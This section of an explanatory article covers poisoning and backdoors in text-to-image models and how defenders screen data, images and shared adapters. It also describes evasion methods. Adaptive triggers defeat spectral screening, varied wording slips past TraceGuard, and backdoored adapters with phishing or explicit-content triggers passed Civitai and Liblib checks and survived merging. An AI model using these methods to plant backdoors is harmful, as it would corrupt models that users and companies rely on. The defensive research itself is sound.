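Next, the pipeline removes copies. This stage compares images with each other, but only to find repeats. Aubin and colleagues used a perceptual hash, which records the coarse pattern of light and dark, to find copies that differ only in size or compression. The hash is unreliable for flipped, cropped or recoloured copies, so they also used SSCD, a neural network trained to recognise copies, which represents each image as 512 numbers. They compared each image with its 64 nearest neighbours and treated any pair with a similarity above 0.75 as copies. On a standard benchmark,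 about 90% of the matches at that threshold are correct.

Removing duplicates stops an attacker from giving one poisoned picture more weight by submitting it hundreds of times. It does little against Nightshade, which can corrupt a concept with about 100 different photos. When MONET's pipeline finds duplicates, it keeps the version with the highest resolution and aesthetic score, so an enlarged, poisoned copy of a photo could replace the clean original.

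### Known abuse material and unsafe images

A check for known abuse material compares an image's hash or web address with a list of known material. Aubin and colleagues used the stricter version of Re-LAION, the cleaned reissue of LAION-5B, and dropped any LAION image missing from it. Few of the 1.29 million images they removed could have been known abuse material, because LAION had found only 2,236 links to such material in all of LAION-5B. The rest probably failed Re-LAION's broader safety filters.

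A list can't identify new material, so the pipeline also needs classifiers, which estimate from the pixels whether an image is unsafe. Aubin and colleagues ran two public detectors and one of their own, and removed an image if any of the three flagged it. If the detectors made their mistakes independently, the combined miss rate $m$ and false positive rate $f$ would be

$$m = m_1 m_2 m_3, \qquad f = 1 - (1-f_1)(1-f_2)(1-f_3)$$

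where $m_i$ and $f_i$ are the rates for each detector. Three detectors that each miss 10% of unsafe images and wrongly flag 0.2% of safe ones would together miss 0.1% and wrongly flag about 0.6%. Real detectors often learn from similar images and so miss some of the same ones, which makes the combined miss rate higher.

The team then searched the dataset for the 100 images most similar to a few known unsafe ones and checked the results by eye. They found nothing harmful, but the inspection covered only a tiny part of the 118.6 million images.

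Unsafe-content classifiers can catch openly violent or explicit pictures. They are unlikely to catch the poisoned images in BadReward, which look like ordinary traffic accidents but have an encoded representation that resembles blood. These classifiers also don't flag harmless content such as a planted logo. A watermark detector might flag a logo pasted across a picture, but it could miss one that blends into a backpack and looks like part of the product. Even a perfect classifier wouldn't guarantee a safe model, since in *No Safe Dose* a model trained on no flagged images still produced unsafe pictures.

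### CLIP similarity with a threshold

A CLIP filter keeps an image-caption pair only if its CLIP similarity reaches a threshold:

$$f(x) \cdot g(y) \ge \tau$$

Here $f(x)$ and $g(y)$ are the vectors for the image and the caption, both scaled to length 1, and $\tau$ is the threshold. LAION's threshold of 0.3 may not suit a company's own captions or another version of CLIP. The retailer could score the studio photos whose captions it has checked, then choose the threshold that 95% of them pass.

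The filter can catch a completely wrong caption, but it is weaker when only one word is wrong, because the rest still fits the image. A photo of a brass lamp captioned "wooden table lamp with linen shade" could easily pass. Most of the truthfully captioned images that Naseh and colleagues generated for their backdoors passed.

CLIP models are public, so an attacker can also optimise images to pass the filter. When Wu and colleagues did this, most of their mislabeled pairs passed. The filter still removes clean data, and at the 5% false positive rate in their test, it would remove more than 5 million clean images from a dataset of MONET's size.

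Long captions cause another problem. CLIP processes at most 77 tokens (words or parts of words) and ignores the rest, so a false statement after that point doesn't affect the score. Aubin and colleagues found that CLIP scores agreed poorly with human judgements of long captions, and they reported results from LongCLIP, a version that accepts more text. MONET's published stages don't include a CLIP threshold. Its team wrote new captions with several vision-language models instead.

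### Checking the caption against the picture

A vision-language model can check individual facts that a single similarity score would combine. *VDC* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes a method that generates questions about a labelled image, has a vision-language model answer them from the picture, and measures how far the answers contradict the label. For the lamp captioned "wooden", a useful question would be what the base is made of. If the model answered "brass", the retailer could correct the caption or drop the photo.

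Zhu and colleagues designed VDC to find both accidental labelling errors and backdoor poisons with false labels. *HMGIE* (2024) extends this kind of check to inconsistencies at several levels of detail. *TraceGuard* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) lists a newer method, MFBD, that also uses pretrained vision-language models to find mismatches between images and text.

A simpler version has a second model caption the image and compares the two captions. This can expose Wu and colleagues' attack on captioning software. If one captioner labels a statue as a cat and the other labels it as a statue, the company knows one is wrong. The second captioner should be as different from the first as possible, since some of the altered images also fooled commercial captioners that the researchers had no access to.

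MONET includes captions from several models, so its users could compare them without captioning the images again. Producing those captions took about 79% of the roughly 175,000 hours of graphics-card time used to build the dataset, or nearly five seconds for each image in the final dataset. At that rate, captioning the retailer's 2,000 photos would take less than three hours.

These methods check whether a caption contradicts its image, so they miss poisoned images whose captions merely leave something out. In Naseh and colleagues' attack, the picture shows a red tie that the caption doesn't mention. A second caption might mention the tie, but almost every caption omits something, so a filter that rejected all omissions would reject most of the dataset. These methods also miss the logos in Silent Branding, which the captions don't mention.

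The retailer can test its check by deliberately mislabeling 100 of its photos. If the check caught 90 of them, the true detection rate for that kind of error would probably lie between about 84% and 96%. The result would apply only to similar errors, because a check that catches lamps captioned as chairs may still miss brass captioned as gold.

### Detecting small pixel changes

When the caption is true but the attacker has altered the pixels, a defender can look for the alteration. Anyone can download Nightshade and similar tools, so Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues used them to make protected images and trained a detector on those images (*LightShed*, USENIX Security 2025).

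Martin, Chan and Ma (2025), in *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models*, explain how the detector works. An autoencoder suppresses the visible content of the picture and reconstructs only the added pattern, $\hat\delta$. For a clean picture, the reconstruction should be nearly blank. The detector then computes the Shannon entropy of the reconstruction:

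$$H(\hat\delta) = -\sum_k p_k \log p_k$$

where $p_k$ is the share of the reconstruction's pixels with value $k$. A blank reconstruction has an entropy of zero, and a varied one has a higher entropy. If the entropy exceeds a threshold, about 0.07 by default, LightShed flags the picture. It can then subtract $\hat\delta$ to remove most of the alteration.

Foerster and colleagues report a true positive rate of 99.98% on Nightshade images and no false positives. They also report that a single detector can recognise several kinds of protection. Martin and colleagues tested the detector without retraining it and got more mixed results.

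| Pattern added to the image | Share flagged |
|---|---|
| Nightshade | 93.8% |
| Glaze, a tool that hides an artist's style | 50.0% |
| Nightshade followed by Glaze | 100% |
| Random noise | 77.1% |
| Random noise enlarged twofold | 41.7% |
| Random noise enlarged fourfold | 0% |

These percentages are only a rough guide because they appear to come from 48 variants of each pattern on a single base picture, many of them faint. Across all patterns, LightShed flagged 31% of the faintest variants and 72% of those at medium strength. The lower figure for Nightshade therefore doesn't contradict the original result, which came from images protected in the normal way.

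LightShed had not been trained on enlarged random noise, and it missed the coarsest version completely. That noise is harmless, but the result suggests that the detector could also miss a new kind of poison. It flagged ordinary random noise 77% of the time, so grainy photographs might trigger it too. A company should therefore run any such detector on its own clean photos before using it to reject a supplier's.

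LightShed also can only detect an image if it contains a hidden pattern to reconstruct. The images in Backdooring Bias and Silent Branding show the planted detail in plain view and contain no such pattern.

### Why artists object to LightShed

LightShed can remove the protection that artists add to their pictures with Glaze or Nightshade, so a company could train on the pictures without the artists' consent. This could affect many people, since the two tools have been downloaded over 8.8 million times in total, according to the LightShed project page.

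Detection alone threatens artists much less than cleaning the images and training on them anyway. *Nightshade* argues that if companies detected its images and left them out of training, the tool would still work as a "do-not-train" filter.

The LightShed team published its work to let artists know that their protection tools have serious weaknesses, according to the University of Cambridge's *AI art protection tools still leave creators at risk, researchers say*. The team releases its code only on request and only for research, so a company that wants a similar detector would probably have to train its own on protected copies of photos it owns.

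A company that finds a Nightshade image should drop it and ask the supplier about the licence. The photographer may have sold the picture for training and forgotten to supply an unprotected copy, or may never have agreed to training.

### Treating images instead of removing them

A company might prefer to repair suspicious images, especially if it has only a few photos of a product. The simplest repair is to resave each picture as a JPEG, which discards fine detail and weakens many small alterations. Compression stopped Wu and colleagues' attack on captioners until they designed images to survive it.

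Recaptioning replaces a false caption but leaves the pixels unchanged. It can therefore correct the label on a picture of a cat captioned "dog", but it can't remove a Nightshade perturbation or a hidden logo from an image.

Pleimling, Abdullah and colleagues (2026), in *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need...*, used general image-to-image models such as FLUX.1 [dev] to redraw protected pictures, with prompts as simple as "Denoise this image". The method removed the protection in eight case studies and beat LightShed at removing Mist, another tool against style copying. Restricting access to LightShed's code therefore gives artists little protection.

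The case studies covered style protection, watermarks and defences against deepfakes, so they don't show that redrawing would neutralise Nightshade's concept poisoning. Redrawing can also change the product in a photo. The method first adds noise to the picture, and more noise destroys the alteration more reliably but is more likely to change the subject. The researchers processed images at 512 by 512 pixels. A lamp with fine engraving could come out with a slightly different pattern, which the retailer's model would then learn. Redrawing could also erase a mark that a supplier had added to trace misuse of its photos.

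Safe-Zone Training changes the training as well as the images. Styborski, Lyu and colleagues (2025) developed it for textual inversion, which teaches a model one new pseudo-word. In *When and Where do Data Poisons Attack Textual Inversion?*, they measured Stable Diffusion 1.5's denoising loss on 1,000 clean images and 1,000 poisoned ones at 21 noise levels. The poison raised the loss at low and medium noise but left it unchanged at high noise. It also shifted the focus of training from the subject to irrelevant parts of the picture.

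The defence first compresses each image as a JPEG. It then trains only at high noise levels, and only on the part of the picture that shows the subject. With these last two changes, the denoising loss becomes roughly

$$L = \mathbb{E}_{x,\,\epsilon,\,t \ge t_{\min}}\left[\,\lVert M \odot (\epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, \tau(y)) - \epsilon) \rVert_2^2\,\right]$$

where $t_{\min}$ is the lowest time step used and $M$ is a mask that is 1 over the subject and 0 elsewhere. The symbol $\odot$ means that the software multiplies the error by the mask at each position.

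JPEG compression alone wasn't enough for textual inversion to learn from the poisoned images. In these tests, the full method worked against six kinds of poison and outperformed earlier defences. With it, textual inversion depicted the new subjects about as well as it did when trained on clean images.

This may not hold for the retailer's adapter. Textual inversion leaves the image model unchanged, so the model can draw fine texture as well as before. An adapter has to learn a product's texture through its own weights, and much of that learning happens at the low noise levels that Safe-Zone Training skips. The method may also be weaker against Nightshade, which makes the whole latent resemble another object, because that resemblance could survive at high noise. The mask would exclude a logo planted on the wall behind a lamp, but not one on the lamp's base.

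For a small dataset, discarding a suspicious photo and asking for the original is usually safer than treating it. Treatment makes more sense when no replacement exists and the company has permission to use the photo.

### Why clean-label poisons pass

An attacker can avoid both false captions and hidden pixel patterns by changing something visible but minor. In *Vis-Poison*, Liang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this on systems that look up a picture to answer a question. Unlike in fine-tuning, the poisoned picture misleads the model only while it answers and never changes its weights. But the defender still has to recognise an edited picture among genuine ones, so their tests of screening tools are relevant here.

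The researchers used an image-editing model to change only one detail of a picture, such as the number of toes on a rooster. They ran two kinds of check on 180 poisoned images. TruFor, an image-forensics tool that looks for signs of editing, blocked seven of them (3.89%). Its average score was 0.11, far below its default threshold of 0.5. The editing model may have left few of the traces that TruFor looks for.

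For the other check, a model captioned each picture, and software screened the caption for malicious instructions and checked its facts on the web. This blocked 41 images (22.78%). It usually failed because the caption described the rooster but didn't count its toes. The same check blocked every sample from an older attack that hides instructions in text.

The caption check in this study didn't compare two captions or question the model about the picture, as VDC does. A question about the toes might have revealed the edit, but a caption that said only "rooster" wouldn't prompt VDC to ask one. The study also doesn't report what share of clean images the tools would block, so it's unclear whether a lower threshold would be practical.

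Fine-tuning attacks have the same advantage. Li and colleagues point out that these filters measure whether a pair is plausible, while an attack depends on the combined effect of many pairs on training. An attacker can make each pair more plausible without losing that effect. A reviewer would have no reason to reject one photo of a bald politician in a red tie, because it is suspicious only alongside the 399 other photos that show the same thing.

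## Screening a dataset as a whole

Poisoned examples that look normal one at a time may stand out when a defender compares them with the rest of the dataset. The defender uses a neural network to turn each example into a list of numbers, called its representation, so that similar examples get similar lists. The earliest methods come from research on image classifiers, which give each picture one label. Researchers later adapted the idea to captioned images.

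### Activation clustering and spectral signatures

*Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (Chen, Carvalho and colleagues, 2018) builds on the observation that a classifier can give two images the same label for different reasons. In one test, a poisoned classifier recognised real speed-limit signs by their appearance, but it also labelled stop signs as speed limits if they had a sticky note on them. The two groups of signs produced different activity in the network's last hidden layer.

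To use this, the defender trains a classifier on the untrusted data and records that activity for every training image. The software then takes one label at a time, compresses the recordings to a few dimensions and divides the images into two clusters. It always finds two, so the defender has to decide whether the division means anything. In these tests, clean labels split roughly in half, while a label with 10% poison would have one cluster of about that size. The defender can also compute a silhouette score for each image:

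$$s = \frac{b - a}{\max(a, b)}$$

Here $a$ is the image's average distance to the others in its cluster, and $b$ is its average distance to those in the other cluster. A high average score means the clusters are well separated. The method assumes that poisoned images separate from clean ones and make up less than half of the images with that label.

Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, also examined one label at a time, but looked for the direction in which the representations vary most. If $r_i$ is the representation of image $i$ and $\bar r$ is the average for the label, the software subtracts $\bar r$ from every $r_i$ and stacks the results as the rows of a matrix. The matrix's top right singular vector, $v$, is the direction of greatest variation. Each image's outlier score is its squared projection on that direction:

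$$\tau_i = \big((r_i - \bar r)\cdot v\big)^2$$

A group of poisons that lies away from the clean images stretches the data towards itself, so its members get high scores. The defender removes the highest-scoring images and retrains. Tran and colleagues proved that the two groups can be separated if

$$\lVert \mu_c - \mu_p \rVert^2 \ge \frac{6\sigma^2}{\varepsilon}$$

where $\mu_c$ and $\mu_p$ are the average representations of the clean and poisoned images, $\sigma^2$ is an upper limit on the variance within each group in any direction, and $\varepsilon$ is the poisoned share of the label. At a share of 5%, the averages must be about 11$\sigma$ apart, and at 0.1% about 77$\sigma$. The method can work at smaller distances, but the guarantee gets harder to meet as the poison gets rarer.

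On CIFAR-10, adding 250 poisoned images to a label with 5,000 clean ones made a classifier mislabel about 90% of test images containing the trigger. Removing the images that the screening method scored as most suspicious often eliminated the backdoor. However, the defender has to guess the maximum number of poisoned images, and the method removes 1.5 times that number from every label, including labels that contain no poison. With a guess of 250, it removes 375 images per label.

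Captioned datasets have no such labels. The retailer could group its photos by product, but an attacker who spread a trigger across the catalogue would leave only a few poisoned photos in each group.

### Poisons that blend in with clean data

Attackers soon found ways to keep poisoned images from forming a separate group. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) tested whether spectral signatures could find 100 poisoned images among 800. Even with the poisoned label known and 135 images removed, the method found none of the poisoned images for most pairs of labels.

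*Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses* (Qi, Xie and colleagues, 2022) presents attacks designed to defeat this kind of screening. Some images with the trigger kept their correct labels, so the classifier had to use the ordinary content of the picture as well as the trigger. The trigger also varied between images, which scattered their representations. The table shows the share of 150 poisoned CIFAR-10 images that each method removed. SPECTRE is a later method that also uses robust statistics.

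| Attack | Spectral signatures | Activation clustering | SPECTRE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible patch | 98% | 100% | 100% |
| Faint overlay | 54% | 0% | 96% |
| Adaptive overlay | 13% | 0% | 7% |
| Adaptive patches | 10% | 0% | 0% |

After SPECTRE screened the data, the adaptive patch attack still succeeded 95% of the time. Making the overlay attack harder to detect lowered its success rate without any defence from 89% to 77%. Both adaptive attacks became much easier to detect when Qi and colleagues used 1,000 poisoned images, because the trigger left a stronger statistical trace.

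Poisoning more of a dataset doesn't always make the poison easier to detect, though. *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection in Healthcare Imaging* (2026) reports that with 10% of CIFAR-10 poisoned, activation clustering found none of the poisoned images and spectral signatures did little better than chance. The paper attributes the clustering failure to a fixed limit on the size of a suspicious cluster, but offers no explanation for the poor performance of spectral signatures.

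### ASSET and the use of trusted images

Pan, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *ASSET*, tried to force the two groups apart instead of hoping that they would separate. Their method needs a small set of images that the defender knows to be clean, 1,000 in most tests. It trains a detector network with two opposing goals:

$$\min_\theta \;\; \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{x \in B} L(x,\theta) \;-\; \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x \in D} L(x,\theta)$$

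where $B$ is the trusted set, $D$ is the suspect dataset, $\theta$ are the detector's weights and $L$ is a loss. The first term lowers the loss on trusted images, and the second raises it on the whole suspect dataset. For clean images in $D$, the two effects roughly cancel because these images resemble the trusted ones. The poisoned images have no counterpart in $B$, so their loss stays high.

If the poison is rare, clean images dominate the second term and the difference disappears. ASSET therefore uses another, simpler network to pick the most suspicious images in each batch, and raises the loss only on those. To choose a cut-off without knowing the poison rate, it sets aside the half of the dataset with the highest losses, fits a normal distribution to the other half, and flags any image whose loss would be extremely unlikely under that distribution.

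Pan and colleagues compared ASSET with older methods on classifiers trained from scratch and on fine-tuned ones. These are the average shares of poisoned images found:

| Method | Trained from scratch | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| ASSET | 95.8% | 97.2% |
| Spectral signatures | 51.9% | 46.7% |
| Activation clustering | 48.9% | 30.3% |

The two columns cover different attacks, so they can only be compared roughly. But the researchers also compared the same attacks in both settings and found that poisoned and clean images overlapped more after fine-tuning. A pretrained network already represents images well, so a few poisoned examples change its representations less. This is a problem for companies that want to use the older methods, because most of these companies fine-tune.

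Pan and colleagues drew their trusted images from the same collection as the clean images in the suspect dataset. If the retailer used its own 1,400 studio photos as the trusted set for checking the supplier's 600, the detector could flag the supplier's photos just because the lighting was different. Supplier photos that the retailer had compared with the original camera files would be a better trusted set.

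### Local density in image-text data

*Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining* (Huang, Erfani and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to screen captioned images without class labels. The method is to train a CLIP model on the untrusted dataset, then examine the image representations in random batches of 1,024. At a poison rate of 0.01%, a poisoned image has about a 90% chance of being the only one in its batch. In that case, its nearest neighbours are clean images, which lie relatively far away.

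The software measures this isolation by comparing distances. Let $d_k(q)$ be the distance from image $q$ to its $k$-th nearest neighbour, and let $N_k(q)$ be its $k$ nearest neighbours. The simplified local outlier factor is

$$\mathrm{SLOF}_k(q) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{o \in N_k(q)} \frac{d_k(q)}{d_k(o)}$$

An image about as isolated as its neighbours scores close to 1, and a more isolated one scores higher. Dividing by the neighbours' distances keeps the method from flagging every image in a sparse part of the dataset.

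With one type of image encoder, a poisoned image scored as more suspicious than a clean one at least 97% of the time in all ten attacks. With another, the figure fell to 71% for a clean-label attack, although that attack rarely worked. Removing the most suspicious 10% of the data and retraining cut the success rates of most attacks to below 1%. Scoring about 2.3 million pairs took 15 minutes on four graphics cards, but the CLIP model had to be trained first, which took around 100 hours of graphics-card time.

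The method also found problems that nobody had planted. Conceptual Captions 3M contained many placeholders for images that were no longer available, each still paired with the original caption. It also contained 798 similar pictures of birthday-cake candles with identical captions. Huang and colleagues recovered a pattern from a public CLIP model that made the model label 99% of test images as that cake, so the repeated pictures had created an accidental backdoor.

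### TraceGuard's premise

An attacker can evade a check for isolated images by making sure the poisoned ones aren't isolated. When Li and colleagues developed TraceGuard in 2026, they looked for a property that an attacker can't remove without weakening the attack. They assumed that a small number of poisoned images can change a model only if many of them push its training in the same direction.

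They define $\Delta J$ as the increase in the attacker's intended behaviour caused by adding the poisons, and $\kappa$ as the increase needed for success. If $\varepsilon$ is the poison rate, they approximate the increase as

$$\Delta J = R + \varepsilon \sum_{z \in Z} I(z)$$

Here $z$ is a pattern that several poisons share, such as a phrase or a false association between two objects, and $Z$ is the set of such patterns. $I(z)$ is the combined influence of the poisons that carry $z$, and $R$ covers everything the approximation leaves out. If $R$ is too small to make the attack succeed by itself, at least one pattern must satisfy

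$$I(z) \ge \frac{\kappa - |R|}{\varepsilon\,|Z|}$$

A lower poison rate requires more influence from the remaining poisons. But an attacker who uses many patterns increases $|Z|$ and needs less influence from each one.

The defender can't measure $I(z)$ before training, so TraceGuard looks for its likely traces in the dataset. Li and colleagues tested this approach by weakening five attacks without changing the number of poisons. The weaker the attack, the harder the poisons were to distinguish by these traces. CLIP similarity caught at most 13% of the successful poisons at a false positive rate of 5%.

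### The six features

TraceGuard computes its features with public CLIP encoders, so it doesn't have to train a model on the suspect data. It compares each image-caption pair with its ten nearest neighbours, first by image and then by caption.

| Feature | What it measures | Suspicious value |
|---|---|---|
| Image-to-text support | Whether pairs with similar images have similar captions | Low |
| Text-to-image support | Whether pairs with similar captions have similar images | Low |
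| Neighbour disagreement | Whether going from image neighbours to caption neighbours leads to different pairs than the reverse | High |
| Image-text support gap | How much less similar the neighbours are in the other medium | High |
| Text-span frequency | How common the caption's most repeated phrase is in the dataset | High |
| Text-span erasure gain | How much deleting one phrase increases image-to-text support | High |

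For pair $i$, with image $x_i$ and caption $y_i$, the two support scores are

$$S_{x\to y}(i) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j \in N_x(i)} e(y_i)\cdot e(y_j), \qquad S_{y\to x}(i) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j \in N_y(i)} e(x_i)\cdot e(x_j)$$

where $e$ gives the representation, scaled to length 1, and $k$ is 10. $N_x(i)$ and $N_y(i)$ are the nearest neighbours by image and by caption. If the retailer's supplier captioned a lamp as a vase, the most similar images would be other lamps. Their captions would differ from "vase", so image-to-text support would be low.

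Text-span frequency is

$$F(i) = \max_{z \in A(i)} \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{u \in D} \mathbf{1}\{z \in A(u)\}$$

where $A(i)$ is the set of short phrases in caption $i$, $D$ is the dataset, and $\mathbf{1}$ is 1 if pair $u$ contains the phrase and 0 otherwise. A phrase found in 50 of the retailer's 2,000 captions scores 2.5%. Honest captions also repeat phrases, especially in a product catalogue, so this feature is weak evidence unless others agree with it.

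### Combining the rankings and choosing how much to remove

The features have different scales, so TraceGuard converts each one to a percentile, with the most suspicious pairs at the top. It then ranks the pairs in five ways. One ranking combines the two support scores, one uses neighbour disagreement alone, and one uses each pair's highest percentile on any feature. Another uses the higher of erasure gain and frequency, and the last uses the higher of erasure gain and support gap. Separate rankings help because an attack may be obvious on one feature and invisible on the rest. When Li and colleagues averaged all six features instead, attacks succeeded 24% to 100% of the time in five tests, compared with at most 3.2% for the full method.

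Each pair gets an agreement count, $a_i$, for the number of rankings that place it in their top 10%. TraceGuard chooses the ranking whose top pairs have the most support from the others, then tries cutting it off at fixed shares from 1% to 70%. For the top share $p$, the contrast $c_p$ is the average agreement count above the cut-off minus the average below it. The method considers only cut-offs with a contrast of at least 1, and picks the one that maximises

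$$p\,(c_p - 2)$$

Suppose the contrast is 3.5 for the top 1%, 3 for the top 5% and 2.2 for the top 10%. The respective scores are 0.015, 0.05 and 0.02, so TraceGuard would choose 5%. It uses the data to set the share it removes, without knowing the poison rate.

This first selection may contain unusual clean pairs and miss less conspicuous poisons. TraceGuard then searches for phrases that are common in the selection but rare elsewhere, and gathers every pair that contains them. If there are none, it looks for a sharp drop in the feature values near the top of a ranking. It removes the resulting set with the highest contrast, or the first selection if no other set qualifies. On one attack, these later steps raised the share of poisons caught from 5% to 100% and reduced the share of clean pairs removed from 20.1% to 4.4%.

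### Results on 19 attack configurations

Li and colleagues tested TraceGuard on eight attacks on models that match images with text, nine on vision-language models that write about images, and two originally designed for image encoders. They compared it with three other filters.

| Filter | Poisons removed | Clean pairs removed |
|---|---|---|
| TraceGuard | 98.4% | 5.4% |
| VDC, which questions a model about each picture | 46.9% | 23.0% |
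| CLIP similarity | 36.5% | 4.6% |
| Local density | 7.4% | 3.8% |

In this comparison, local density found only 4.8% of the poisons from a simple patch attack, which is surprising given Huang and colleagues' own figures. The two teams used datasets of different sizes, but it is unclear how much of the gap this explains. A company should test either method on its own data, using poisons it has planted.

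Models trained on the filtered data had an attack measure of at most 1% in 13 of the 19 configurations. Catching most of the poisons does not always stop an attack. TraceGuard removed 91% of the poisons in an attack called ToxicTextCLIP, yet the attack's success rate rose slightly, from 93% to 94%. In a separate test, removing every poison reduced the rate to 1.6%, so the 9% that TraceGuard missed were enough to sustain the attack.

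### Where TraceGuard fails

An attacker who knows the method can sometimes avoid it. For one attack, varying the wording in two ways cut the share of poisons caught from 100% to 13% and raised the success rate after filtering from 1.6% to 16.5%. Two other attacks remained detectable with up to eight wordings. Changing the images as well hid the poisons in one of these attacks, but also reduced its success rate without any defence from 87% to 8%. Hiding the poisons can therefore weaken an attack, as the premise implies, but this does not hold for every attack.

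The method also removes clean data from datasets that contain no poison. It discarded 5% to 10% of each of three clean single-source datasets, and 20% of a clean mixture of sources. Within the mixture, it removed 41% of the pairs from Conceptual Captions 3M but only 6% from one part of COCO. This is a particular concern for the retailer because the captions for its studio and supplier photos are written in different ways. If TraceGuard treated the supplier's photos like those from Conceptual Captions, it would discard about 250 of the 600 even if none were poisoned.

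Small changes to the setup could also determine whether TraceGuard worked. Against an attack called BadCLIP++, it found every poison with one CLIP encoder but only 1% of them with another. In a test of different poison rates, it missed every BadCLIP++ poison at all four nonzero rates below 5%, but in the main experiment it had caught them all at a rate of about 0.3%, judging by the number of pairs removed. When Li and colleagues put four attacks in one dataset, TraceGuard caught at least 90% of the poisons from three of them and almost none from BadCLIP++.

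### Evidence for text-to-image models

None of TraceGuard's 19 configurations involves an image-generation model. No one appears to have published a test of a whole-dataset screen on the trigger-free logos in Silent Branding, or on ordinary text-to-image fine-tuning data with planted backdoors.

The most closely related results are discouraging. *VAGUEGAN* (2025) applied spectral signatures to a poisoned image generator of an older type, in which a second network judges whether pictures look real. The screen used the second network's representations and found 10.5% of the poisoned images, and 70% of the images it flagged were clean. One detector that Duan and colleagues tried on poisoned preference data measured how far each preferred image's representation lay from the clean average. A poisoned image outscored a clean one about 81% of the time, but at a false positive rate of 1% the detector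 caught only 6.4% of the poisoned images.

TraceGuard would probably struggle with the logos. The captions never mention them, so there is no repeated phrase to find. A small logo on a backpack may also change the image's CLIP representation too little to alter its neighbours. TraceGuard may also struggle with Nightshade images, because their pixel changes target the text-to-image model's image encoder, and a CLIP encoder may still represent them as ordinary dogs. A defender could instead compute the neighbours from the text-to-image model's own latents, but this would need testing.

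TraceGuard has a better chance of detecting mislabeled pairs or a trigger phrase that recurs in otherwise unrelated captions. Its basic argument doesn't depend on the type of model, since poisons have to influence an image generator's training too. It remains unknown whether these six features reveal that influence.

### How many of the removed pairs are poisoned

Even a filter that catches nearly all the poisons can remove mostly clean data, because there is so much more of it. If $\pi$ is the poison rate, $r$ the share of poisons removed and $f$ the share of clean pairs removed, the poisoned share of all removals is

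$$\frac{r\pi}{r\pi + f(1-\pi)}$$

In a dataset of 100,000 pairs, 100 of them poisoned, TraceGuard at its average rates would remove about 98 poisoned pairs and 5,395 clean ones, so less than 2% of the removed pairs would be poisoned. For half of the removed pairs to be poisoned, the filter could remove no more than about 0.1% of the clean pairs.

A company with a large web dataset may accept this, since losing 5% of the pairs usually does little harm and nobody has to decide which removals were correct. But the company can't treat a removed pair as evidence against whoever supplied it.

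The retailer, by contrast, has 20 poisons among its 2,000 photos. The same rates would remove nearly all the poisons and about 107 clean photos, which is acceptable if the losses are spread evenly across products. But if a product has only four photos, most of each photo's ten nearest neighbours show something else, so legitimate photos of a rare product can look suspicious. Automatic removal could delete every picture of a lamp that the retailer needs its model to learn. For a personalisation set of five images, these methods are useless, and the company should check each picture and its source instead.

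### When people should review the results

At ten seconds a pair, the retailer could review its 127 flagged photos in about 20 minutes. The 5,493 flagged pairs from the larger dataset would take around 15 hours, which is still possible for an important model. For a dataset the size of MONET, with 103.8 million pairs, reviewing the flagged pairs would take more than 15,000 hours.

In a random sample of 50 of those 5,493 pairs, a reviewer would probably see at most one poisoned pair, and wouldn't recognise it if it looked normal. Reviewers need to see related pictures together. Chen and colleagues recommend shrinking all the images in a suspicious cluster and arranging them in a mosaic. In their traffic-sign test, the mosaic for a group of supposed speed-limit signs plainly showed stop signs with sticky notes.

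The retailer could make a similar mosaic for each product and supplier, with the captions alongside, and include some unflagged photos for comparison. A red tie or an unfamiliar logo that keeps appearing would be much easier to notice this way.

A mosaic won't reveal changes that are too faint to see. If flagged photos from one delivery look normal, the retailer can ask the supplier for the original files or retrain its adapter without that delivery.

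## Poisoned checkpoints and adapters and how to detect them

Retraining without a suspicious delivery works only if the retailer starts from clean weights. Its base model and style adapter both came from other people, and either could have contained a backdoor before the retailer started fine-tuning. Screening the 2,000 photos wouldn't find a backdoor already in the weights.

### Why clean fine-tuning data isn't enough

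Fine-tuning corrects a model's behaviour on the captions in the training set. If none of them contains the trigger, the loss does not directly penalise the planted output.

A calculation for one linear layer shows how little may change. Suppose training example $i$ gives the layer an input vector $h_i$. To a first approximation, one pass through the data changes the layer's weights by

$$\Delta W = -\eta \sum_i \delta_i h_i^{\top}$$

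where $\eta$ is the learning rate, which sets the size of each update, and $\delta_i$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's output. If the trigger produces the vector $h_t$, the layer's response to it changes by

$$\Delta W h_t = -\eta \sum_i \delta_i \,(h_i \cdot h_t)$$

When $h_t$ is nearly perpendicular to the inputs $h_i$ from clean captions, every product $h_i \cdot h_t$ is close to zero, and the trigger works almost as well after clean training as before. In a real model the vectors overlap a little, so clean training can slowly weaken a backdoor. *Awakening the Hydra* reports that further fine-tuning gradually weakened the backdoors.

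LoRA training, which leaves the tampered weights in place, weakened the backdoors less than full fine-tuning did. *Semantic-level Backdoor Attack against Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) describes a more durable backdoor in Stable Diffusion 1.5 that still succeeded more than 90% of the time after either kind of fine-tuning on clean data.

### Poisoned adapters on sharing sites

In *Customization under Fire*, Chen and colleagues tested whether an attacker could distribute a backdoor through adapter-sharing sites. They made two kinds of malicious adapter. One produces a brand's logo or a phishing link when the prompt contains an ordinary word, so any customer might activate it. The other produces explicit or violent pictures when the prompt contains a secret phrase that the attacker could sell. Both kinds still produced the art style that the adapter advertised.

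The researchers tried four attack goals with five adapters each. In these 20 laboratory tests, the attack success rate ranged from 85% to 100%.

They then uploaded adapters with the logo and phishing attacks to Civitai and Liblib, two large sharing sites, and generated pictures with the sites' own tools. Every upload passed the standard checks. The sites scan and review the preview images and compare file hashes to catch reposts, but the researchers found no check of what the weights do. They reported a success rate of about 100% on both sites, although some individual adapters on Civitai scored as low as 85%.

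The backdoors also survived merging. Chen and colleagues merged a poisoned adapter with clean ones, one after another. After the fifth merge, the planted content still appeared in every test image generated with the trigger. The paper's abstract gives the number of merges as more than five, but the detailed results stop at five. A company that downloads a popular merged adapter may therefore receive a backdoor from a component that the uploader never examined.

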